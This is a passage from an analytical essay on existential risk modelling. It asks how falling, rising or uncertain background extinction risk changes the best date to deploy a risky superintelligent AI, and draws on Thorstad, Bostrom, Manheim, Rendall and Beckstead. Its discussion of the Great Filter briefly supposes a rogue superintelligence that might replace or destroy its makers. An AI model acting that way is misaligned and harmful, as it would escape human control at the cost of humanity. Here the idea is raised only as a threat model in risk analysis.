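| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The value is large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving it. If the later risk is 1 percent per century, the safe period lasts only about 100 centuries on average.

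If the dangerous period is short, believing that present risk is high no longer makes reducing it seem less valuable. A small proportional cut in risk raises the chance of reaching safety most when the risk per century, r, is 1/N, where N is the length of the period in centuries. For a two-century period, that is 50 percent. In the worked example, replacing the 20 percent risk with 8.7 percent, Ord's total without AI, lowers the value of the cut from 16 centuries to 8.

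If the risk later falls to 0.1 percent per century and stays there instead of continuing to fall, even the "safe" period lasts only about 100,000 years on average.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a lasting fall: economic growth, greater wisdom and the settlement of space. Another argument is that superintelligent AI will end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of one entity that can manage every other risk. Thorstad sets this argument aside as too complicated to assess in the paper, and critics consider the omission a serious gap. However, it is right to leave the argument out when estimating λ, because the timing model already counts the AI's protection as the benefit of deploying it.

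### Growing wisdom and better institutions

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord compares humanity to a young person and says it could mature by acquiring "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience and unity. A group can have virtues that its members lack, so humanity could become more patient even if individuals didn't. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that an optimist could expect prejudice to decline this century and people to get used to thinking about global risks.

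Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how such familiar, moderate trends would reduce risk enough. Going from 20 percent to 0.1 percent is a 200-fold reduction. A country with 5 percent of the world's people bears about 5 percent of the harm from extinction, so a world government would have only about 20 times as much reason to prevent it. Governments could also become more patient, and some countries have appointed commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

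A united world with 20 times as much reason to reduce a risk wouldn't necessarily reduce it 20-fold, because the result depends on how much the extra effort improves safety. Unity could also remove some dangers directly, since countries with a common government have no need to aim nuclear missiles at each other. But Ord estimates that a lasting peace between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of existential risk, far less than a 200-fold reduction.

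The objection about patience seems weaker. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a planner who discounts welfare by 2 percent a year still spends enough on safety to make the risk fall. Governments might therefore do much more to reduce the risk, even without caring about the distant future, if they took proper account of the danger to people alive today and effective protection were available.

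It is harder to see how the improvement would last. The worked example requires institutions that keep the risk at 0.1 percent for hundreds of centuries. New START, a fairly successful treaty, lasted 15 years.

### Settling other planets

Parfit gave a different reason for optimism in a 2015 talk. A large asteroid could wipe people out while they all live on Earth, but they would be much safer once they had spread to other planets. Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation would have to travel into space for the same reason, and *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković 2019) defends a similar view.

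Space settlements would help against natural hazards, since an asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, but natural hazards are a tiny part of the total risk. Thorstad doubts that settlements could do much about the larger dangers soon enough. Anyone able to kill everybody on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to Mars as well. People spread across many star systems might have years of warning before a danger reached them, but humanity won't be that widely spread for many millennia.

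In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), Matthew Rendall replies that not every settlement has to be safe. He argues that distance would make wars between planets difficult and give the inhabitants little to fight about, much as Bolivia and Bhutan have no reason to fight. A pathogen or a harmful computer program can spread only if someone receives it, and some groups would settle other planets to get away from everyone else. With enough settlements, humanity could have a long future even if only a few survived.

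This argument works well for dangers that strike settlements separately. Suppose there are ten settlements, each with an independent 20 percent chance of dying out in a given century. The chance that all ten die out is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. But if there is also a 1 percent chance per century of a disaster that destroys all of them, the total risk is about 1 percent, and adding settlements won't lower it. In the table, the value of a cut in risk collapses at that level. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely such shared dangers are. Ord expects disease, war and tyranny to be somewhat correlated between planets, and a few other risks to be almost completely correlated.

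Readers who commented on Rendall's essay also raised practical problems. A settlement on Mars would need more advanced technology than people need on Earth, and it would depend on supplies from Earth for a long time, so it might die out if people on Earth did. One commenter replied that a settlement would only have to outlast a pandemic or nuclear winter and then send people back. Another argued that more civilisations would mean more chances for one to invent something that could destroy all the others.

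A self-sufficient space settlement seems very unlikely within the next few decades, so the possibility of one makes almost no difference to λ over the waits in the earlier examples. An isolated refuge on Earth could provide some of the same protection much sooner.

### Inventions that nobody can take back

People who think the present is dangerous usually blame new technology. But Thorstad notes that, by the same reasoning, one might expect the risk to rise, because people will invent far more powerful technologies in future.

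In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

Humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to build. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to make a bomb. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which it needed only glass, metal and a battery. In that world, Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have made the same discovery. Governments could have tried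 to confiscate all glass and watch everyone closely, but people who wanted to destroy cities would probably still have destroyed many.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which describes the world today, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and there is no reliable way to solve global problems that need cooperation. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

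Devastation here includes any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, so the hypothesis could be true even if extinction risk were low. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Vulnerabilities can also close if people invent affordable protection against a dangerous technology. Clean air might protect people this way from most pathogens that spread indoors. If no protection is possible, as may be true of mirror bacteria, people have to rely on preventing misuse. Bostrom thinks that in the worst cases this would take constant worldwide surveillance and much stronger global governance. Those powers could lower extinction risk but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship.

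The total risk from the urn depends partly on how many balls are left. Suppose, for illustration, that each major invention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Humanity would then have a 90 percent chance of surviving 100 more inventions, but less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 5,000. Our survival so far tells us little about how dangerous each invention is, because even at this rate humanity would have a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 of them.

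### Growing dependence on complex systems

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim argues that civilisation could collapse even if it never invents a technology that would by default destroy it. As technologies accumulate, each comes to depend on many others, so a failure in one can make the rest fail. Manheim suggests that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes practically certain.

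A simple calculation shows the problem. If a system needs all of its N components, and component i fails with probability F_i, the chance that the whole system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N).

If each component has a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a year, a system that needs all its components has about a 0.3 percent chance of failing with three components and a 9.5 percent chance with 100. Farmers once needed little more than a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could borrow from their neighbours when something went wrong. Many farms now depend on satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and a single failure could affect thousands of them at once.

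Manheim states three assumptions and says the hypothesis fails if any of them is false. At least one essential system, such as agriculture, must keep becoming more efficient in ways that make it less resilient. Economic growth must not produce such abundance that people can easily afford backups for everything. And weaknesses must stay hard to find, so that some failures always come as a surprise.

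The last assumption is the most doubtful, because people can design for resilience. Computer networks are very complex, yet they keep working when individual machines fail. Manheim replies that engineers prepare for the faults they expect and may leave a system exposed to others. But backups can also protect against some unexpected faults. If a farm can use either of two independent suppliers, each with a 0.1 percent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million.

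Collapse is also much less severe than extinction. Hundreds of millions of people might die if modern farming failed, but people who grow their own food with simple tools depend on it much less. Fragility seems more likely to add to λ by weakening a society that then faces a pandemic or nuclear winter. Manheim himself thinks the danger is probably not yet critical.

### Whether a permanent fall is an unlikely pattern

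*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), an earlier version of the same work, concluded that the hypothesis is probably false. The 2023 version concludes only that it is not well supported. How much this matters depends on how likely the hypothesis was to begin with.

Sceptics say that few quantities stay low for hundreds of thousands of years, rise sharply within a century, and then drop to almost nothing and stay there forever. Anyone who predicts that extinction risk will follow this pattern needs strong evidence.

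Defenders of the view that extinction risk will fall reply that the alternatives are also strange. The survival record shows that the risk was low for most of human history, so anyone who thinks it is high now already accepts that it rose sharply. The remaining question is whether it will stay high or fall, and a 20 percent risk in every century from now on is not an obvious default. A temporary rise would resemble a dangerous disease, in which the risk of death usually rises for a while and then drops if the person recovers.

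This reply makes a convincing case that the risk will be lower in a thousand years, if humanity survives that long. The larger values in the table depend on the much stronger claim that the risk will fall soon, fall enormously and stay low. Suppose that after two dangerous centuries it drops to 0.01 percent per century, but every later century has a 1 in 100 chance of being as dangerous as this one. The 10 percent cut is then worth about 8 centuries, compared with 160 if the risk stays low. The recent growth in usable nuclear stockpiles suggests that such relapses are a real possibility.

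In *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), Rendall argues that uncertainty about the annual risk is enough to make a long future more likely than a constant rate suggests. At Stern's figure of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. But the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. If 0.1 and 0.01 percent are equally likely to be the true rate, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 percent, nearly all of it from the case where the lower rate is right.

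The average of the two rates, weighted by how likely each is, starts at 0.055 percent a year and falls to 0.036 percent after 1,000 years of survival, because surviving is evidence for the lower rate. As with asteroid surveys, the estimate falls but the actual risk doesn't. Uncertainty about which rate is correct doesn't raise the value of reducing risk in Thorstad's simple model, because a 10 percent cut is worth a tenth of a century at any constant rate.

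Uncertainty about whether there is a time of perils has a much larger effect. Rendall puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent. If there is a 5 percent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 percent per century after two dangerous centuries, and it otherwise stays at 20 percent, the 10 percent cut adds about 8 centuries to humanity's expected survival. So the hypothesis can matter a lot even if it is probably false. However, Rendall's figure is a personal judgment, and it includes the possibility that a benign superintelligence removes the other risks, so the figure for a world without such an AI should be lower.

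λ is also a sum of many hazards, which arguments about the shape of a single curve do not account for. It can become very low only if every large hazard falls and no new one takes its place. If there were five large hazards, each with an independent 80 percent chance of coming under permanent control, the chance of controlling all five would be about 33 percent. That chance would be higher if one change reduced several of the hazards together.

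## How a falling, rising or temporary background risk changes the best date

Binder's rule needs only a small change if the background rate varies. The chance of success at date t is still S(t)p(t), and people still lose a fraction λ of their remaining survival probability each year, but the fraction now depends on the year. The planner should wait as long as

p′/p > λ(t).

This condition contains only the rate at date t, so it doesn't depend on risks that people have already survived or on the average rate over the century. Later risks don't affect it either, but they determine whether a much later date would be better still and whether people should deploy the technology at all.

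The examples use the same numbers as before. Deploying today would carry a 50 percent risk, that risk falls at a rate of k = 0.1, and the background rate today is 0.1 percent a year.

### Steady changes

| Background rate, starting at 0.1% | Best date | Background rate on that date | Deployment risk accepted | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 5% of its value each year | 78 years | 0.002% | 0.02% | 98.0% |
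| Falls by 2% | 49 years | 0.04% | 0.4% | 96.6% |
| Constant | 39 years | 0.1% | 1% | 95.2% |
| Rises by 2% | 33 years | 0.19% | 1.9% | 93.7% |
| Rises by 5% | 26 years | 0.37% | 3.6% | 91.3% |

A simple formula gives nearly the same dates. If λ starts at λ₀ and falls at a yearly rate g, then λ(t) = λ₀e^(−gt). Since p is close to 1 at the best date, the planner should deploy roughly when kq₀e^(−kt) = λ₀e^(−gt), which gives

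t* ≈ ln(kq₀/λ₀)/(k − g).

When the background rate λ is rising, g is negative. The effect on the best date depends on how fast λ changes compared with the deployment risk q. If λ falls a fifth as fast as q, the wait is about a quarter longer than with a constant λ.

As g approaches k, the best date gets later and later. If λ falls as fast as q, at 10 percent a year, waiting longer is always better in this example, because the yearly gain in p remains at least 50 times the background rate. A planner who followed the rule exactly would then never deploy, but humanity would still have a 99 percent chance of surviving. After a century, all further waiting combined could add only about 0.002 percentage points to the chance of success.

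Slow changes in background risk make little difference to the best date. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, the hazard eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year. A background rate that fell at that speed from today would delay deployment by less than two years. Changes in λ also matter less when safety progress is fast. With Gan's k of about 1.03, a 2 percent yearly rise or fall in λ moves the best date by only about six weeks.

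A planner who wrongly assumes a constant rate will deploy after 39 years. If the rate is really falling by 2 percent a year, the chance of success is 96.4 percent, compared with 96.6 percent at the best date. If it is rising by 2 percent a year, the chance is 93.3 percent instead of 93.7. Assuming a constant rate is therefore fairly harmless when the rate changes slowly. Faster changes make the assumption riskier, mainly when the rate is rising. The same mistake lowers the chance of success by 0.7 percentage points if the rate falls by 5 percent a year, but by 3.7 points if it rises by 5 percent a year.

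These results assume that q falls exponentially. Under the straight-line assumption in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, q instead falls by one percentage point a year, and the planner should wait 50 years under the falling background rate, the constant one and the one that rises by 2 percent. None of these rates reaches 1 percent a year in that time, so each extra year of safety work removes more risk than it adds until q reaches zero.

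In Gan's scenario, the danger during a pause grows about 250-fold in 18 months. This danger comes from AI systems already in use, so it is not background risk, but the trade-off is the same. A pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research builds safety knowledge about four times as fast as one that gives all computing power to customers. But because the danger grows so fast, the safety pause stays worthwhile only about two months longer, until month 16.7 rather than month 14.8.

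### Deploying or never deploying

The rule finds the best date for deployment, but people could also decide never to deploy. Deploying at date t is better than never deploying only if

p(t) > the chance of surviving all background risk after t.

With a constant rate, the right side is zero, which is why the constant-rate model always recommends deployment eventually.

A lasting fall in λ overturns this result. If the rate falls by 2 percent a year, the total future hazard is 0.001/0.02, or 0.05, so humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving without the technology. Deploying today at a 50 percent risk would be far worse than never deploying. Deploying becomes better than never deploying after about 29 years, when the deployment risk and the remaining background risk are both about 2.8 percent. The best date is another 20 years later.

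Even on the best date, the technology raises humanity's chance of lasting survival only from 95.1 to 96.6 percent. With a constant rate, it raises that chance from zero to 95.2 percent. The best dates under the two assumptions are only ten years apart, but humanity needs the technology far more if the rate is constant.

If the background rate is falling, a technology that isn't getting safer can also become less worth deploying over time. Suppose its deployment risk stays at 3 percent. Deploying it today gives humanity a 97 percent chance of surviving, compared with 95 percent without it. After about 25 years, the remaining background risk is below 3 percent, so from then on it is safer not to deploy the technology.

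The choice between deploying and never deploying is hardest when safety work can reduce the deployment risk, q, but can't eliminate it. If q falls towards zero, deploying on the best date can't be worse than never deploying, because a planner could get the same result by waiting almost forever. If q instead falls towards 2 percent, a planner who believes the background rate is constant should deploy after about 39 years. A planner who believes the background rate is falling by 2 percent a year should never deploy, because q stays above the remaining background risk at every date. If q could fall to 1 percent, this second planner should deploy after 49 years.

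In many models, the result of this comparison follows directly from an assumption about background risk. According to the 2025 revision of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, a growing literature studies the trade-off between technological growth and existential risk in settings where standing still is perfectly safe. In such a setting, a planner who cares only about survival should refuse any technology that carries any risk. Assuming a constant background rate leads to the opposite conclusion, while with a falling rate the answer depends on the numbers.

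Natural hazards probably won't decline to zero by themselves, so strictly speaking they restore the conclusion that people should deploy eventually. But at a natural rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, the limit on waiting is about 600,000 years for a technology with a 50 percent deployment risk. That is too distant to justify accepting much risk in the next few centuries, when people may well find safer ways to deal with asteroids and volcanoes.

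### Dangerous periods that end

Suppose the background rate is 0.01 percent a year, except during a period of great danger that begins in year 20, when it is 1 percent. Under the rule, the planner should wait until just before the danger begins and then deploy, because another year of safety work in year 20 would raise p by about 0.7 percent of its value, which is less than the new background rate.

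Whether this is the best plan depends on how long the danger lasts. If it lasts 20 years, deploying just before it begins has a 93 percent chance of success, while waiting until year 62, when the danger has passed and q has fallen to 0.1 percent, has only an 81 percent chance. If the danger lasts five years, waiting is better, with a 94 percent chance of success.

The two plans are about equally good if the danger lasts six and a half years. In general, the planner should compare the deployment risk just before the danger begins, here 6.8 percent in year 20, with the total background risk of waiting until it ends. A long period of moderate danger and a short period of extreme danger are equally good reasons to deploy early if they add the same total hazard.

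The rule can't show which of these plans is better, because each date is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than slightly earlier or later dates. Computer searches can also stop at a local optimum and miss a better one. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024) extends a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might cause extinction. The original code for finding the best pause stopped at local optima, and a corrected version, announced in August 2025, found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed.

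The best plan also depends on when the danger begins. The table assumes that it lasts 20 years.

| Start of the dangerous period | Best plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Wait it out and deploy in year 62 | 81% |
| Year 10 | Deploy in year 17, during the danger | 85% |
| Year 20 | Deploy just before it begins | 93% |
| Year 40 | Deploy just before it begins | 99% |

If the danger begins today, the technology is still so risky that people do better to go without it for all 20 dangerous years. If the danger begins in year 10, safety work still makes the technology safer quickly enough to justify waiting through seven of the dangerous years, but not all 20.

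*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* also models a time of perils that starts on a set date, but its question is whether faster science is worth the extra danger. The starting date has little effect on the answer. If the perils begin in 15 years instead of next year, the level of danger at which science stops being worthwhile is only about 17 percent higher. The date matters more for deployment because the planner can use a protective technology before the danger arrives. It would matter less if the danger grew gradually, since the planner would then have no obvious last safe moment to deploy.

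The straight-line assumption reverses the advice for the danger that begins in year 20. If q drops by one percentage point a year, another year of safety work always raises the chance of success by more than a 1 percent background risk lowers it. The planner should then wait until year 50 even if the danger lasts 20 years, because waiting would succeed 82 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for deploying just before the danger begins.

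The approach of superintelligence might cause the dangerous period. Bostrom suggests that AI systems just short of general intelligence could help people make new biological weapons or control swarms of drones, or could raise the stakes between rival states enough to cause a major war. These systems might also bring medical breakthroughs, but clinical trials and worldwide distribution take years. Bostrom therefore thinks a sudden change in death rates around that time would more likely be a rise than a fall, which is a reason to keep any pause at that stage short.

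If existing AI keeps λ high for as long as people hold back superintelligence, they can't wait out the danger. In the example, a jump to 1 percent in year 20 would then be permanent, and the best plan would be to deploy just before it. But if people could bring λ back down within a few years by other means, such as better defences against pathogens, waiting would again be worthwhile.

An expected fall in λ can justify delaying deployment even before the fall happens. Suppose λ is 0.1 percent and the planner has reached year 39, when it would normally deploy. If a treaty or a new defence is certain to cut λ by 90 percent within about seven years, the planner should wait for the cut and then keep waiting until year 62. If the cut will take longer than that, the planner should deploy at once.

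Bostrom makes a similar point about individual deaths. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years at present death rates. The example depends on confidence in the breakthrough, just as waiting longer because λ is expected to fall depends on confidence that it will. A planner who waits for a treaty that never comes accepts extra background risk for little gain in safety.

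### The benefit of lowering the background rate

Lowering the background risk λ makes each year of waiting safer, so it becomes worth waiting longer for a safer technology. If λ is a constant 0.05 percent a year instead of 0.1, the best date to deploy moves from 39 years away to 46. The total background risk during the wait still falls, from 3.8 to 2.3 percent, and the deployment risk falls from 1 to 0.5 percent. The overall chance of success rises from 95.2 to 97.2 percent.

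Most of this gain comes from the lower risk during the wait. If the planner halved the rate but still deployed after 39 years, the chance of success would already be 97.1 percent. Lowering λ is therefore valuable even if competition or politics prevents the planner from changing the deployment date.

For small reductions in λ, the chance of success rises proportionally by roughly the reduction multiplied by the wait. Halving the risk from engineered pathogens would raise the chance of success by about 0.6 percentage points under Ord's estimate, about 0.25 points under the tournament specialists' estimate, and close to zero under the superforecasters' estimate.

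A temporary measure can help a lot without changing the best date. Suppose people halve λ for 20 years, starting now, and it then returns to 0.1 percent. The planner should still deploy after 39 years, because λ will be back to normal by then, but the chance of success rises to 96.2 percent. A permanent halving that starts in year 20 moves the date to 46 years and raises the chance only slightly more, to 96.3 percent, so protection available now is worth having even if it is temporary.

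Faster safety work can have the same effect on survival as lower background risk. In the constant-rate model, the chance of success depends only on q₀ and the ratio λ/k, so doubling k and halving λ both raise it to 97.2 percent. The best date comes after 23 years if k doubles and after 46 years if λ halves. A planner who cares only about eventual success should choose whichever is cheaper, but one who also wants the technology's benefits soon should prefer faster safety work.

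In *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden likewise suggests that the model's discount rate could be read as the yearly extinction risk from causes other than AI. The best pause was longer when this rate was lower, although that result comes from the calculations containing the error. Houlden also points out that a pause won't make AI safer unless people invest in safety work. If k is close to zero during the delay, a lower λ makes waiting less dangerous but gives no reason to wait.

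### When the technology removes only part of the risk

Binder's model assumes that successful deployment ends all other danger. A more cautious assumption is that successful deployment only lowers the yearly extinction rate from λ to λ₁. If λ₁ is above zero, extinction is still eventually certain, so the chance of lasting survival is zero whatever date the planner chooses. The planner could instead maximise humanity's expected survival time. After a successful deployment, humanity would survive another 1/λ₁ years on average.

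Waiting a year then has two benefits. People live through that year, and the technology becomes safer. The cost is the chance of dying out during the year and losing the long future that success would bring. Per unit of time, the benefits equal the cost when

1 + kq/λ₁ = λ(1 − q)/λ₁,

and solving for q gives the deployment risk the planner should accept:

q* = (λ − λ₁)/(λ + k).

Bostrom derives the same threshold for individual deaths. When λ₁ is zero, the threshold reduces to the original λ/(λ + k). When λ₁ equals λ, the threshold is zero and the planner should never deploy, because the technology adds danger without removing any.

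With λ at 0.1 percent, the best date to deploy a technology that removes 90 percent of the background risk is about 40 years away, only a year later than for one that removes all of it. The best date is 46 years away if the technology removes half the risk, and 62 years away if it removes a tenth. Binder's assumption therefore makes little difference if the technology removes nearly all the risk, but it leads to deployment much too early if most of the risk would remain.

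Maximising expected survival time is open to question, because a small chance of an extremely long future can dominate the average. Suppose the planner instead wants the best chance that people will still be alive on a particular distant date, say in a thousand years. The rule becomes

p′/p > λ − λ₁,

which gives almost the same deployment dates. It also makes the reason clearer. Only the part of the background risk that the technology would remove counts as a cost of waiting. If a superintelligence could stop pandemics but not nuclear war, the planner should leave nuclear war out of the rate used to choose the date.

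λ₁ must also include any lasting danger from the technology itself. Gan's main scenario assumes that the danger from AI ends once development is complete, perhaps because an AI that is still under human control can help make its successors safe. If instead the AI adds as much yearly risk as it removes, λ₁ is no lower than λ, and even a perfectly safe launch doesn't justify deployment.

The best date is a much stricter standard than being better than never. Deploying today gives a longer expected survival time than never deploying if

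q₀ < 1 − λ₁/λ.

If the technology removes 90 percent of the background risk, deploying it is better than never having it at any deployment risk below 90 percent. But the planner should wait until the deployment risk is below 0.9 percent, because waiting makes the technology much safer. An argument that people would be better off with a risky technology than without it forever is therefore weak support for deploying it now.

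### When the rate is constant but unknown

So far we have assumed that the planner knows the current and future values of λ, but in reality nobody does. A constant but unknown rate behaves like a falling one because continued survival is evidence for a lower rate, as in Rendall's calculation.

Suppose λ is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent a year. The expected rate is 0.51 percent today, but it falls to 0.28 percent if people survive a century and to about 0.017 percent if they survive 500 years.

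Biologists and psychologists use the same reasoning to explain impatience. An animal that stores food may lose it to a thief. With a known, constant hazard rate, the value of the store falls exponentially with time. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes an argument by Sozou that, if the hazard rate is uncertain, the animal should average over the possible rates, and the value then falls hyperbolically. It drops quickly at first and more slowly later. In one exact case, where the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the chance of surviving to time t is

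S(t) = 1/(1 + mt),

and the expected rate at that time is m/(1 + mt). With a mean of 0.1 percent, the expected rate takes a thousand years to halve.

*The discount rate is not zero* describes a similar result by the climate economist Martin Weitzman. Over long periods, the average discount rate approaches the lowest plausible rate, because the possibilities with high rates soon stop contributing to the average. Gollier objected in 2004 that this depends on judging projects by their expected present value. If people judge them by their expected future value, the effective rate rises towards the highest possible one. The objection doesn't apply to a planner who maximises the chance of success, because the chance of surviving to a given date is the average of the chances under each possible rate, weighted by how likely each rate is today.

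The effect on the deployment date is small because deployment usually comes long before survival has provided much evidence about the background risk. If that risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent, the best date is 24.6 years away, compared with 23.4 years if the risk is treated as a known constant equal to the average, 0.51 percent. In the exponential case with a mean of 0.1 percent, the date moves by less than half a year.

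The conclusion that people should deploy eventually still holds under this kind of uncertainty. The expected rate falls, but every possible rate is constant and above zero, so extinction without the technology is still certain. Doubt about whether the actual rate will keep falling has a much larger effect. Suppose λ is equally likely to stay at 0.1 percent a year forever or to fall from that level by 2 percent a year. Humanity then has about a 48 percent chance of lasting survival without the technology, so the planner should refuse any technology whose deployment risk will never drop below 52 percent, even though the constant-rate model would recommend it.

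People can also have good reason to lower their estimate of λ while the true rate is rising. If each of the two possible rates in the first example rose by 0.3 percent of its value a year, the expected rate would still fall at first, because each year of survival would be evidence against the higher rate, and that evidence would lower the estimate faster than the growth in the rates raised it.

We learn about λ only slowly by surviving, and better evidence could be very valuable. Learning today whether the rate is 1 percent or 0.01 percent would raise the average chance of success from 85 to 88 percent. By comparison, halving a known rate of 0.1 percent would raise the chance of success by only two percentage points.

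## Delay when the main danger is other new technologies

A yearly rate, even a changing one, works well for dangers whose total risk grows steadily while people wait. But nearly all of the non-AI risk Ord estimates is human-made, and much of it would come from technologies nobody has invented yet. If an invention is dangerous mainly when it first arrives, a delay adds none of that risk unless it lasts past the arrival, when it adds all of it.

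Suppose a new weapon will arrive in a known year with a one-off 5 percent chance of causing extinction, unless people have already deployed a superintelligent AI that can make it harmless. There are no other dangers. As before, deploying the AI today would carry a 50 percent risk, which falls at a rate of k = 0.1. The planner can deploy the AI just before the weapon arrives, or face the weapon first and then wait until the AI is safe.

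| Year the weapon arrives | AI deployment risk just before | Better order | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | Weapon first | 95% |
| 20 | 6.8% | Weapon first | 95% |
| 30 | 2.5% | AI first | 97.5% |
| 40 | 0.9% | AI first | 99.1% |

If the weapon arrives after year 23, when the AI's risk falls to 5 percent, it is better to deploy the AI first. But a planner who spread the weapon's risk evenly over 40 years would use a background rate of 0.13 percent a year and deploy in year 37. If the weapon arrived in year 30, humanity would then face both risks, and its chance of success would be 94 percent instead of 97.5 percent.

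An even rate works better if nobody knows when the weapon will arrive. If it is equally likely to arrive in any year of the next century, each year of delay adds about 0.05 percentage points of risk, much as a state risk would. Usually people know a little more about the timing, as they do with mirror bacteria.

### Meeting superintelligence first

The case for developing AI before other dangerous technologies goes back to Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom argued that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face that risk anyway. If that went well, the superintelligence could then protect people from advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both. Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" seemed to be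 the way to minimise overall risk.

With a 10 percent extinction risk from AI and 5 percent from nanotechnology, the total is 10 percent if AI comes first and 14.5 percent if nanotechnology does. Only the total matters for comparing the two orders, because counting only AI catastrophes would make it seem safer for nanotechnology to come first. In that order, the chance that AI causes extinction drops from 10 to 9.5 percent, but only because nanotechnology might kill everyone before AI is built.

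In this argument, the AI's risk is the same in either order. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* objects that hurrying to build AI first leaves less time to make it safe, which could cancel the benefit or raise the total risk. At k = 0.1, building the AI five years earlier raises its risk from 10 percent to 16.5 percent, which is more than the total risk of facing both dangers in the original order. Changing the order is then worthwhile only if it shortens preparation by less than about four years.

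By 2014 Bostrom was less keen on speed. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he opposed faster progress in computer hardware largely because he thought the state risks of waiting were low compared with the step risk from AI.

The same page summarises an objection by Kenzi Amodei. We see no civilisations spreading between the stars, so something, known as the Great Filter, must stop nearly all of them from doing so. It probably isn't a rogue superintelligence, which would spread just as visibly as the civilisation it replaced. If the filter still lies ahead of us, it may therefore be something that civilisations meet before they build superintelligence, in which case waiting would be more dangerous than Bostrom thought.

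This is weak evidence about λ. The obstacle may lie in the past, for instance if life hardly ever begins, and the main reason to place it in the future is a disputed way of reasoning from our own existence. An AI could also destroy its makers and then not spread into space. Even if the argument is right, a planner can't use it to work out which invention to fear or when to expect it.

### What a year of earlier AI is worth

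In *Differential Technological Development*, a 2015 post for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Beckstead tried to quantify the trade-off. He used the median estimates from the 2008 Oxford survey, which were 19 percent for extinction by 2100 and 5 percent for extinction caused by AI. He spread the remaining 14 percentage points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe AI would reduce all other risks to almost nothing. On these assumptions, getting AI a year sooner removes 14/85, or about 0.16, percentage points of other risk.

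Earlier AI would also be less safe. The two effects balance if each year of speed-up raises the 5 percent AI risk by 0.16 percentage points, or 3.3 percent in relative terms. For a ten-year speed-up, they balance if the risk rises by 33 percent in relative terms.

Beckstead didn't estimate how much the AI risk would rise, but gave an example. If 20 more years of research would halve it, from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, each year would remove 0.125 percentage points on average. That is less than 0.16 points, so speeding up AI would make extinction less likely.

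However, a small change to the example can change the result. If the AI risk fell exponentially instead of in a straight line, research would remove more than 0.16 points a year at first, and waiting would be worthwhile for about a year and a half.

The break-even increase is another form of Binder's condition. When the AI risk q is small, waiting is worthwhile if k is greater than λ/q. The table repeats Beckstead's calculation with the other estimates of extinction risk, or existential risk in Ord's case.

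| Source | Non-AI risk per year, percentage points | AI risk | Break-even yearly change in AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 0.16 | 5% | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.008 | 0.38% | 2.1% |
| Tournament specialists | 0.04 | 3% | 1.3% |
| Ord | 0.09 | 10% | 0.9% |
| Metaculus, 2026 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.9% |

The yearly background risks differ 20-fold, but the break-even changes differ less than fourfold, because people who worry more about other dangers tend to worry more about AI too. The break-even changes are all well below the 10 percent a year in the running example. So whether to delay may depend less on which group of forecasters is right than on whether safety work lowers AI risk by more than a few percent a year. But the AI estimates already include guesses about when AI will arrive and how well people will have prepared, as Beckstead pointed out, so they don't measure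 the risk of deploying it today.

Beckstead had little confidence in the survey's numbers and warned that risks from future technology are unlikely to be spread evenly over the century. These risks seem small now, will presumably peak when the technology is more advanced, and may then decline as people learn to prevent or respond to disasters. If AI would arrive in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing, a form of advanced nanotechnology, in 2060, getting AI sooner wouldn't reduce the nanotechnology risk, because AI would come first anyway.

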